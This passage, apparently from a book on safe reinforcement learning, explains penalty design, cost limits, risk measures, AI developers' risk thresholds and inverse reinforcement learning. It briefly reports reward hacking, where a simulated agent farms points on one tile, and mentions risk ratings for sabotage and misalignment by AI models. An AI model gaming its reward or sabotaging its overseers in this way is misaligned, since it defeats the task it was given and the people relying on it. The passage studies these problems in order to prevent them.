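Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue in *ROSARL* that a separate cost is a second function the designer must write, and that it can be as hard to write as the reward. They propose keeping a single reward and calculating how large its penalty for unsafe states must be. An earlier paper, *Safe Value Functions* (2021), had derived sufficient conditions under which penalising failure produces behaviour that is both safe and optimal. *ROSARL* looks for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the rest of the reward contains, and calls this the Minmax penalty.

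Their theory covers tasks that end when the agent reaches one of several final states, some of them unsafe. The size of the penalty depends on two properties of the environment:

- The diameter *D* is the longest time, in average steps, that any policy which eventually finishes can take to end a run from any state. In a longer run, the agent has more reward to gain or lose by avoiding an unsafe state.
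- The controllability *C* measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. For two policies, take the largest difference in this chance from any starting state. *C* is the smallest such difference among all pairs of policies, leaving out choices that have no effect. It is 1 if the agent fully controls what happens and close to 0 if the outcome is mostly chance.

If ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the formula for the reward in an unsafe state is

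$$\bar{R}=\min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

The paper illustrates this with a chain of four states: a start, a middle state, a goal and an unsafe state next to the start. Every step has a reward of −1 until the run ends, and R_max is 0. One action leads from the start to the middle state with probability 1 − *p* and to the unsafe state with probability *p*. The other action swaps these probabilities. From the middle state, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − *p* at each step and otherwise stays where it is.

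When *p* is 0, reaching the goal takes two steps and returns −2, while reaching the unsafe state takes one step. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the agent does best by going straight there. The unsafe state has to give less than −2 to prevent this. *D* is 2 and *C* is 1, so the formula gives exactly −2.

When *p* is 0.1, *D* is still 2, but *C* falls to 0.8, the difference between a 90% and a 10% chance of avoiding the unsafe state. The formula gives −2/0.8 = −2.5, but a direct calculation shows that a smaller penalty is enough. An agent that reaches the middle state has used one step and needs another 1/0.9 = 1.11 on average, for a return of −2.11. The safer action is therefore better whenever the unsafe state gives less than −2.11. At *p* = 0.4, the formula gives −10, although anything below −2.67 would be enough.

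The formula gives a penalty that is large enough for the chain, but usually larger than necessary. The 2023 paper includes a theorem that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, but the chain is a counterexample, because a smaller penalty of 2.3 is safe when *p* is 0.1. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a poster on the same project, replaces this theorem with a weaker one, in which diameter and controllability only bound the Minmax penalty. It adds that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case.

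In practice, the agent uses the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far for any state as the penalty, without calculating *D* or *C*. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this in a grid where the agent had to walk around lava and sometimes slipped in a random direction. Small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The penalty the agent estimated was a reasonable compromise, and it grew as slipping became more common.

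They then used a harder version of a Safety Gym task in which any collision ended the run. Agents trained with CPO or the Lagrangian method collided fairly often, even with a cost limit of zero. The agent with the estimated penalty collided much less often and still completed the task, although it earned less reward. Ending the run at a collision suited their method, because its theory only covers unsafe states that end a run.

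A later version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* by Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), uses the same estimate and presents it as something that can be added to any reinforcement learning algorithm without new settings to tune. The idea has therefore survived mainly as a practical rule rather than as the exact formula.

With the Minmax penalty, the designer doesn't have to choose the penalty's size, but someone still has to say which states are unsafe. The basic method also penalizes breaking a vase as much as hitting a child. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest multiplying the penalty by a weight for each kind of harm, but choosing those weights would again require deciding how much one outcome counts against another, which is what made rewards difficult. If the hospital robot could end a run safely by staying parked, the Minmax penalty would in theory keep it parked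 whenever every route carried some risk, just as a strict priority on avoiding injury would.

### Why a limit of zero still left violations

Since costs are never negative, an expected total cost of zero means that the probability of any harm is zero. A limit of zero should therefore be the strictest possible, but agents trained with one still exceed it. To find out why, He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, trained agents in Safety Gym with CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost settled around 0.5, but with a limit of zero it stayed above zero even after training had converged.

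He et al. first tried a stricter limit. A negative limit is impossible to meet, so CPO ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. With a limit of −1, CPO reached zero violations but lost much of its reward. The Lagrangian method behaved about the same as before.

Their next idea was to change the cost. An agent that pays only when it enters a hazard gets no warning beforehand, just as a robot with a sparse reward gets no credit for nearly reaching its goal. He and colleagues therefore tried several costs that gave more frequent feedback:

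- Charging for every step that brought the agent closer to a hazard, in proportion to the distance, quickly eliminated violations with CPO but did serious damage to its reward. The Lagrangian method ended up with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward.
- Allowing the cost to become negative when the agent moved away failed with both methods, because the agent could offset its charges and a total of zero no longer meant that it was safe.
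- Charging a flat 1 for every step closer brought violations to zero or nearly so, but the reward collapsed with both methods.

No hand-written cost worked well with both algorithms, and He and colleagues conclude that designing cost functions has the same problems as designing rewards. They automated the search with a method called AutoCost, which starts with 50 small neural networks that each calculate an extra cost from the robot's distance sensors. It trains agents with both algorithms on every candidate, keeps the 10% with the fewest real violations, makes random changes to those and repeats. Once enough candidates eliminate violations, it chooses among them by the reward their agents earn.

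The winning cost applies when the robot comes near a hazard, which creates a safety margin around it. With this extra cost, both algorithms reached zero violations in the environment used for the search and in three others with a different task or kind of obstacle. It also worked with a wheeled robot, but with a four-legged robot it worked only for the Lagrangian method, because CPO failed to learn the task. Agents trained with the extra cost earned less reward than those trained without it, but much more than agents with a hand-set margin wide enough to prevent violations.

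The original cost fell to the limit of zero, but the total cost, which includes the extra part, never did. The algorithm was therefore breaking the limit even while the robot stayed out of every hazard, so a designer would be wrong to read the limit as a description of the agent's behaviour. The extra cost acts much like a shaping reward, and mixing it into the safety cost makes the limit harder to interpret. He and colleagues acknowledge that the extra cost may also need replacing for a new algorithm or environment.

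AutoCost selects its candidates by counting real violations, so it needs a definition of a violation first. That was easy to write in Safety Gym, where a hazard is a circle on the floor. The experiments show that a correct cost can be hard to learn from and that a search can fix this, but they don't test whether people can write a correct cost for a place like a hospital corridor.

### Whether the limit should ever be above zero

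Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that most research on constrained problems uses the wrong limits. A positive limit makes sense for costs such as battery use or wear, where some amount is acceptable, but they say no amount is acceptable when the cost stands for a catastrophe. In their view, researchers who set a limit of 25 in that case confuse the definition of the problem with an algorithm setting that they adjust until training works.

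They support this with an experiment on ten existing methods. When they raised the cost limit from 0 to 15, the agents became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, the agents earned modestly more reward but were clearly less safe.

A zero limit causes problems for the usual algorithms, though. The cost can never be below the limit, so the Lagrangian method can raise the penalty weight but never lower it. If the weight starts too low, the agent may remain unsafe for a long time, and if it climbs too high, the agent stays too cautious. Whenever a policy exceeds the limit, CPO uses the whole update to reduce the cost, which can produce a safe policy that does nothing useful.

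Wagner and colleagues' own method calculates the largest cost reduction a small policy change could achieve, and requires each update to achieve a fixed share of it, usually 75%. Within that requirement, the update can also increase the reward. They prove that, in a finite environment with exact calculations, the cost falls to the lowest achievable level and the reward rises to the highest level possible at that cost.

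In experiments with a simpler approximation, at least 98% of runs had no violation on the three easier tasks, and 66% to 79% had none on the four harder ones. Some other methods were safer on the harder tasks, but they usually had negative rewards. On two of the harder tasks, the new method's cost averaged 18 per run, which would have exceeded even the limit of 15. The researchers attribute such failures partly to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, and they recommend additional safeguards when a robot goes into use. A target of zero is therefore not a measure of how safe the trained agent will be.

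The argument for a limit of zero is harder to defend when every useful policy carries some risk. Suppose the hospital robot must deliver and has two routes. The main corridor returns 6 points and causes 0.001 collisions on average, while a long basement detour returns 1 point and causes 0.0009. No policy can meet a limit of zero here. The theorem still applies, because it covers the lowest achievable cost even when that is above zero, but following it means taking the basement route. The robot then gives up 5 points per delivery to prevent one collision in 10,000 deliveries, or 50,000 points per collision prevented. That might be justified if every collision broke a patient's hip, but not if most only scuffed a door.

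When there is more than one kind of harm, the instruction may not identify a single best policy. Late medicine can also hurt patients, so the hospital might set a limit of zero on collisions and another limit on late deliveries. Staying parked avoids collisions but breaks the limit on late deliveries, and setting out risks a collision. To minimize total harm, somebody would have to decide how many late deliveries are as bad as one collision.

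In such cases, a positive limit is part of the problem because it represents how much harm people will accept in return for the service. Wagner and colleagues' criticism still applies to limits that nobody chose for that reason. Ray and colleagues used the same limit of 25 for a wheeled robot avoiding hazards and a four-legged one pressing buttons, and the successor to Safety Gym still used it. A hospital that allows one contact per hundred deliveries would have to justify that figure to its patients. It might also care whether those contacts are spread evenly or all happen on one night, but a limit on the average does not distinguish these cases.

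## Putting a number on risk

A hospital that worries more about one very bad night than about the same number of contacts spread over a year could try to measure risk directly, instead of only limiting the average cost. This raises some of the same difficulties as defining rewards and costs, even though a risk is an estimate of what will happen rather than a statement of what somebody wants. To reduce a risk to one number, somebody has to decide which harms count, how to compare them, where the probabilities come from and how much weight the worst cases get. To use the number, somebody also has to decide how much risk is too much.

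Even the word has several meanings. Aven (2010) lists definitions such as the expected loss, or a measure of the probability and severity of harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, start from three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Their answer is a list of triplets,

$$R=\{(s_i,\,p_i,\,x_i)\},\qquad i=1,\dots,N$$

where s_i is a scenario, p_i its probability and x_i the damage it does. For one delivery by the hospital robot, the list might look like this, if at most one thing can go wrong at a time:

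| Scenario | Probability | Loss in euros | Probability of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scuffed door | 0.05 | 50 | 0.0601 |
| Spoiled blood sample | 0.01 | 200 | 0.0101 |
| Injured patient | 0.0001 | 50,000 | 0.0001 |

Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding up the results gives an expected loss of €9.50 per delivery. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that engineers often express this as a rate, in euros per year. At 10,000 deliveries a year, the robot's risk would be €95,000 per year.

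Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability times consequence, because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. They prefer a risk curve, which plots, for each size of loss, the probability of losing at least that much. Since the probabilities are themselves uncertain, they draw a family of curves, each for a different level of confidence. When the curves of two designs cross, neither is riskier at every level of loss. A manager can look at both and decide whether the safer-looking design is worth its price, but a learning algorithm that compares thousands of policies needs a single number to rank them.

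### Harms and their prices

The robot's list leaves out frightened visitors and late medicine. An analyst who forgets a scenario makes the same mistake as a designer who leaves an attribute out of a reward. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US study of nuclear accidents, argued that the true list of scenarios is infinite, so nobody should trust a finite one. Kaplan and Garrick agree that the list is infinite, but reply that any alternative to nuclear power has the same problem. They suggest adding a category called "other" for everything the analyst has not thought of. The analyst can estimate its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. However, a record without such accidents can only limit estimates of how often they happen, and contains no information about how bad one would be.

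An analyst can count several kinds of harm without converting them to a common unit. Kaplan and Garrick's table for a trainload of spent nuclear fuel, for example, gives the probability that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation. The hospital could likewise record injuries and delays in separate columns. But if one policy causes more injuries and another causes more delays, whoever chooses between them has to weigh injuries against delays.

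Money is the usual common scale. To include deaths, economists put a price on small changes in the risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay €100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay €10 million to prevent one expected death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. Much of the evidence for such figures comes from the extra wages employers pay for dangerous jobs. In recent years the US Department of Transportation has used a value of about $13 million.

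The case for such a price is that every safety budget implies one. A government that spends €1 million per death prevented on one road and €100 million on another could save more lives with the same money. Critics such as Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling reply in *Priceless* (2004) that the arithmetic hides moral choices. What people would pay depends on what they earn, so a price based on individual payments would value poor people's lives less. Wages also show what workers accept for a risk they took on, perhaps without knowing its size or having a better offer. In 2003, after public protest, the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped a method that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger people. The hospital would face objections about both age and choice, because many patients are old and few chose to share a corridor with a robot.

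### Probabilities of accidents that have not happened

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a frequency, which is how often something happens in repeated trials, from a probability, which measures how confident somebody is. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles who did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have seen no risk in reaching for his letters, but anyone who knew about the snake would have seen a large one.

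For the robot, a natural start is to run it many times and count the accidents. If its true accident rate were 0.001 per run, and runs were independent, it would complete *n* runs without an accident with probability 0.999^n. This probability drops below 5% when

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995$$

So it takes about 3,000 runs without an accident to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate is below 0.001. If one accident happens during the test, the number rises to about 4,700. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 takes only 29 runs without an accident. Rarer harms need more testing, and the worst harms are usually rare.

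For fatal crashes, the amount of test driving needed becomes impractical. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as US drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A software update in the meantime could make the earlier miles irrelevant, and miles driven on sunny suburban roads would provide little evidence about safety in snow.

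Analysts therefore also use indirect evidence. To estimate how often a turbine will fail, Kaplan and Garrick combine general knowledge of its design, the record of similar plants and the record of the plant itself. They do this with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence. The result depends on the probability assigned before seeing that evidence. Suppose the robot's accident rate is either 0.001 or 0.0001, and it completes 1,000 runs without an accident. An engineer who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand now gives the higher one a probability of 29%. A nurse who was 90% sure of the higher rate still gives it 79%. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with the same information must agree, but an engineer and a nurse rarely have the same information.

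A simulator adds another source of error because its corridors may differ from the real ones. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) train an agent that considers a range of possible environments and gives extra weight to those where it would do badly. They prove that this is equivalent to preparing for the worst average result across a set of probability distributions. In their tests, performance and safety remained robust when they altered the environment. The designer still has to decide which environments are plausible, so the calculation can omit a corridor that nobody thought of.

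### Two policies and five measures

People can agree on the losses and probabilities and still disagree about which policy is riskier. Suppose policy A causes a loss of 1 with probability 0.1, and policy B causes a loss of 100 with probability 0.001. Otherwise, neither causes any loss.

A risk measure turns a distribution of losses into one number. Banks have long used value at risk, or VaR, which is the smallest amount that losses will exceed with at most a chosen probability α:

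$$\operatorname{VaR}_{\alpha}(Z)=\min\{z:\;P(Z>z)\le\alpha\}$$

Here *Z* is the uncertain loss. A 99% value at risk sets α at 0.01. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}\operatorname{VaR}_{\tau}(Z)\,d\tau$$

The two policies then compare as follows:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Less risky |
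|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | tie |
| Probability of any accident | 0.1 | 0.001 | B |
| 99% value at risk | 1 | 0 | B |
| CVaR over the worst 1% | 1 | 10 | A |
| Worst case | 1 | 100 | A |

B's 99% value at risk is zero because 99.9% of its runs cause no loss, and losses in the other 0.1% don't affect it. CVaR includes those losses because it averages over the worst 1% of runs. One in ten of those runs loses 100 and the others lose nothing, so B's CVaR is 10.

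The chosen percentage matters as much as the measure. At 99.95%, B's value at risk rises from 0 to 100 while A's remains 1, so the ranking reverses. CVaR over the worst 10% gives both policies a risk of 1. An analyst who knows which policy the hospital favours could therefore find a defensible measure that supports it.

The probabilities alone don't determine which measure to use. If the losses are repair bills and the hospital makes a million deliveries a year, the good and bad luck mostly even out, and the expected loss is a sensible guide. But if a loss of 1 is a scuffed door and a loss of 100 is a death, the patients may not accept that a hundred scuffed doors are as bad as a death.

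In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) point out that an expected cost treats infrequent severe events like frequent mild ones. They also compare two paths that have similar total costs, though the agent spends up to eight steps in a row in a forbidden zone on one and at most three on the other. They consider prolonged violations more harmful, so they propose a measure based on the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps. This is reasonable for a robot leaning on a patient's arm, but less so for a car, because a single unsafe step can cause a serious crash.

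### Axioms for a risk measure

One way to narrow the choice is to agree on rules that any sensible measure should follow. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit money to cover possible losses. The deposit ρ(Z) is the robot's risk. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected loss, and an extremely cautious one would ask for the largest possible loss. Majumdar and Pavone start from the assumption that losses are in money and add six axioms, borrowed from finance. There is a reason for each of these rules, but each is also open to an objection:

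- Monetary costs: every loss has a price. This gives the deposit a clear meaning and could help with insurance. But it brings in all the disputes about pricing injuries and deaths.
- Monotonicity: if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A robot that costs less whatever happens should not need a larger deposit. The rule is hard to dispute, but a robot can also look cheaper in every outcome because nobody priced the harm it does.
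- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c. A certain fee of €100 adds €100 to the deposit. However, a hospital that has already spent most of its budget may have more to fear from the same gamble.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for any β of at least zero. Switching from euros to cents should not change a decision. But if every loss really became a hundred times larger, the hospital might go bankrupt, which could be more than a hundred times as bad.
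- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots seldom fail together, so a joint deposit can be smaller than two separate ones. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that this applies to a humanoid robot that pays one cost for leaning and another for looking the wrong way, because it cannot do the two tasks separately.
- Comonotone additivity: if two losses always rise and fall together, then ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). A second robot is no protection if it fails whenever the first does. But two injuries at once can overwhelm a small emergency ward, so adding the separate risks may understate the harm.
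- Law invariance: if Z and Z′ have the same distribution, then ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′). The deposit has to cover the same sums whatever causes them. But one robot may spread its accidents across the hospital while another always hurts people on the same ward, and many people would consider that worse.

Some popular measures break these rules. One adds the variance of the losses to their average, to penalise uncertainty. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with four equally likely outcomes, in which one controller loses 1, 2, 3 or 4 and another loses 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first controller never does worse than the second, but its losses vary more, so it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44. The robot picks the second because it has the lower score.

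Value at risk violates subadditivity. If each of two independent robots has a 0.6% chance of losing 100, each has a 99% value at risk of zero. The chance that at least one of them loses 100 is about 1.2%, so their joint value at risk is 100, which is more than the sum of their separate values. Value at risk can also leave out enormous losses. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, two policies each have three outcomes, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first policy loses 1, 2 or 3, and the second loses 1, 1.99 or ten billion. The 70% value at risk is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so the second is rated less risky even though it could lose ten billion.

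The expected loss, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms. So does any weighted average of CVaRs over different worst fractions, and a theorem from finance shows that no other measure does. At every fraction, CVaR either favours policy A or gives a tie, so no measure that satisfies the axioms can favour policy B. A hospital that would rather have one accident than a hundred in a thousand runs has to give up an axiom or change the loss it assigns to each accident. The axioms don't determine the weights, which set how cautious the measure is.

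Applying CVaR to a whole run can also lead to contradictory decisions at different times. Suppose the agency accepts a delivery only if the average loss in the worst two thirds of cases is at most 10. The robot has an even chance of finding the lift out of order. If the lift works, the loss is 10. If it does not, the robot takes another route, with a one-in-three chance of losing 20 and otherwise no loss. The worst two thirds average 10 in either case, so the agency would approve the delivery once it knew whether the lift worked. Before the robot sets out, there are six equally likely losses (20, 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0), and the worst four average 12.5, so the agency refuses. Majumdar and Pavone avoid such contradictions by applying the risk measure one step at a time, starting from the end. They admit that the resulting number is harder to interpret than a CVaR for the whole run.

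### Risk matrices and risk targets

Many organisations skip the calculation and use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability on one side and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. In his 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk, and that it can lead to worse decisions than chance when the more frequent hazards are the less severe ones.

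Suppose the probability bands are below 1%, from 1% to 10%, and above 10%, while the loss bands are below 10, from 10 to 100, and above 100. A hazard with a 9% chance of losing 90 falls in the middle of the grid. A hazard with an 11% chance of losing 11 is in the same loss band but a higher probability band, so it gets a higher rating. Yet its expected loss is only about 1.2, while the first hazard's is 8.1. A matrix takes little effort to make and can get a team talking about hazards, which may be all that anyone can do without data. But a team that spends its safety budget in the order of the ratings would address the hazard with the smaller expected loss first.

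Even a correctly calculated measure of risk can mislead once people have a reason to make it look good. For years California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report how often the automation hands over to the human driver or the driver takes over. Observers used these reports of disengagements to rank companies by miles per disengagement. A company can raise its figure by testing on empty roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they step in. If a car needs 100 interventions in 100,000 miles and the drivers skip half of them, the figure rises from 1,000 miles to 2,000, although the software is the same and the test is more dangerous.

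A trader with a limit on 99% value at risk can sell insurance against an event with a probability of 0.5% and collect the premiums without changing the measure. The model used to calculate the measure is another weak point. In January 2012, a JPMorgan Chase unit that had been exceeding its limit adopted a new model that cut its reported value at risk by about half. The unit's trades lost more than $6 billion that year.

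Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. CVaR would count the losses from the trader's insured event. But it depends on estimates of losses in the rarest cases, where there is the least data to show that a model is too optimistic.

### What AI developers are willing to accept

Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable on its own. People accept a risk for the benefit that comes with it, and even a small risk is unacceptable if they could get the same benefit more safely. Regulators in older industries have nevertheless set numerical limits. Aircraft designers generally have to show that a catastrophic failure is likely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's safety regulator has treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the highest risk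 an industry may normally impose on a member of the public.

Developers of the most capable AI models mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, rather than risk thresholds, which state an unacceptable likelihood or severity in numbers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws this distinction in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers whose policies contain capability thresholds. A typical one is whether a model could help a person with basic training make a known biological weapon.

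Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for risk thresholds in the safety policies of 12 developers. No developer stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, or documented how it had decided. Some put numbers on severity. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for misaligned models because it considered its thresholds for them exploratory. No developer set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. The study covers written policies, so it cannot show how companies actually make decisions.

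OpenAI now has two definitions of severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while its older definition refers to thousands of deaths. The company estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of risk, but it does not publish what probability it would accept. It uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI releases a model with dangerous capabilities only once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, a standard it does not express as a number.

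Anthropic explains why it avoids precise thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quoted the company as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that AI is changing too fast for the company to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. The company asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. It also uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense rather than a legal one, and weighs the risks of its models against their benefits. The policy contains some numbers. One threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation, which measures a capability and its effects rather than the chance of a disaster.

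Anthropic rates risk in words. In its *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, it rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. It sometimes reasons in ratios. If AI sabotage made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, Anthropic would count the expected harm as about half that of the catastrophe risks themselves. Nobody can turn this ratio into a probability without a figure for how likely the catastrophe was to begin with.

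METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and concluded that it did not adequately support the "very low" rating. In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders can see the direction of the change but not its size, because "low" could mean twice the earlier risk or a hundred times as much.

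The August report also breaks risk down much as Kaplan and Garrick would. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic multiplies the probability that a kind of misalignment exists by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The blogger accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The report considers eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, and the blogger also objects that ruling out eight known dangers is weak evidence about unexpected ones.

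Governments have been more willing to define severity than probability. California's law on frontier AI defines severity as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". It makes large developers publish their own safety frameworks and, as Stelling and colleagues explain, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. Violations are harder to detect when a framework is vague. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that developers' frameworks also served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. The companies' preference for words over numbers may therefore have carried over into the law.

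Pressure to quantify AI risk is growing. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. These networks break a risk into linked events and give each a probability that depends on the others. For a cyberattack, the events might be that somebody tries it, that a model helps and that the defences fail. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but experts would still have to supply many of the probabilities.

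The developers have a fair point that a precise figure could give false confidence. Bounding a rate at 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean runs, so no test can show that a catastrophe has a probability below 1 in a million per year. But a company can say how much risk it would accept without being able to measure how much it creates. It could announce, for example, that it would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a thousand deaths. Outsiders could then dispute the figure, and would notice if the company later relaxed it. The experience of banks suggests that once a limit can block a release, the people who estimate the risk have a reason to make their estimates fit the limit, so the estimates would have to come from someone who gains nothing from the release.

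## Rewards and costs learned from people or drafted by models

People wrote the rewards, costs and risk measures described so far by hand, and one response to their faults is to have a computer learn or write them instead. A porter can deliver medicines safely without being able to say how many extra seconds avoiding a bump is worth, so a computer might infer the reward from what the porter does. It might also learn the reward from people's choices between recorded runs, or a language model might write the function from a plain English description. Researchers have tried each approach, first for rewards and then for costs.

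### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour is best. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem, noted that behaviour alone cannot identify the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons:

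- A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour equally good, including the expert's.
- Changing the scale of a reward does not change which behaviour is best.
- The expert's behaviour may be best under two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

The last reason causes the most trouble in practice. In the busy corridor from the earlier example, the fast route saves time worth 2 points but has a 1 in 10 chance of a bump. Any penalty above 20 points per bump therefore explains why a porter always takes the slow route. If the same porter takes the fast route in a quiet corridor, where the chance of a bump is 1 in 100, the penalty must also be below 200 points. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses how behaviour in several tasks, or a mixture of different kinds of data, can reduce this ambiguity.

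*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that less skilled people can help too. Suppose a trainee takes the fast route in the busy corridor, and the hospital knows that the trainee does at most 5 points worse per delivery than the porter. The fast route saves 2 points, so its expected penalty is at most 2 + 5 = 7 points, which means the penalty per bump is at most 70.

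Finding a best policy often doesn't require the exact reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that any reward with the same best policies as the true one is enough. A robot that never leaves the busy corridor could use any penalty above 20, and it needs a better estimate only when it moves somewhere else.

The hospital still has to decide whom to copy, how close to ideal that person's behaviour is, and which attributes the reward may depend on. If the only attributes are time and bumps, and the porter takes the slow route because it passes the coffee machine, the computer will infer that the porter strongly dislikes bumps.

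### Inferring what an expert avoids

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is used to identify the rules an expert obeys. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) argue that a simple reward plus a set of forbidden states or actions often describes behaviour more concisely than a complicated reward. Their method assumes the reward is known and infers what is forbidden.

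It assumes that an expert usually chooses high returns but never breaks a rule. In its simplest form, the probability that the expert takes route *i* is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\ \text{allowed}} e^{r_j}}$$

where r_i is the return of the route and the sum covers every route that the rules allow. Suppose three routes return 6, 4 and 2 points, and a porter takes the one that returns 4:

| Forbidden routes | Probability of the porter's choice |
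|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| The 2-point route | 12% |
| The 6-point route | 88% |
| Both | 100% |

The algorithm adds one rule at a time, choosing the rule that makes the observed behaviour most probable. Here it would forbid the 6-point route first, because the porter gave up 2 points to avoid it. Also forbidding the other route would fit the data even better. In general, the best fit comes from forbidding everything the expert never did, which would leave a robot unable to do anything new. These methods therefore favour the smallest set of rules that explains the behaviour.

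*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to simulated robots with continuous positions and speeds, where a computer cannot check every possible rule. In its example, an expert takes the longer of two routes across a river because a lion is sitting on the shorter route's bridge. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there on the reward alone would take the shorter route. The paper's method trains a neural network to estimate which actions are allowed. The method alternates between training an agent under the current rules and adjusting the network to forbid what the agent does but the expert does not.

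One test used a track with tiles that each gave 3 points. An agent trained on the reward alone stepped back and forth on one tile and scored more than the expert, who went round the track. With the learned constraints, the agent performed as well as the expert. The method stopped this reward hacking without a new reward, but somebody had to demonstrate the right behaviour first.

In another test, a four-legged robot learned to avoid a region behind its starting point. The researchers then applied the learned constraint to a different robot and to a four-legged one with two disabled legs, and both reached expert-level performance. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented violations, but they seem to have forbidden too much, because agents trained with them received less reward than agents trained without constraints. For the transfer to the different robot, the researchers trained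 the constraint only on position, since the two robots had little else in common. A person therefore still had to choose measurements that could express the rule.

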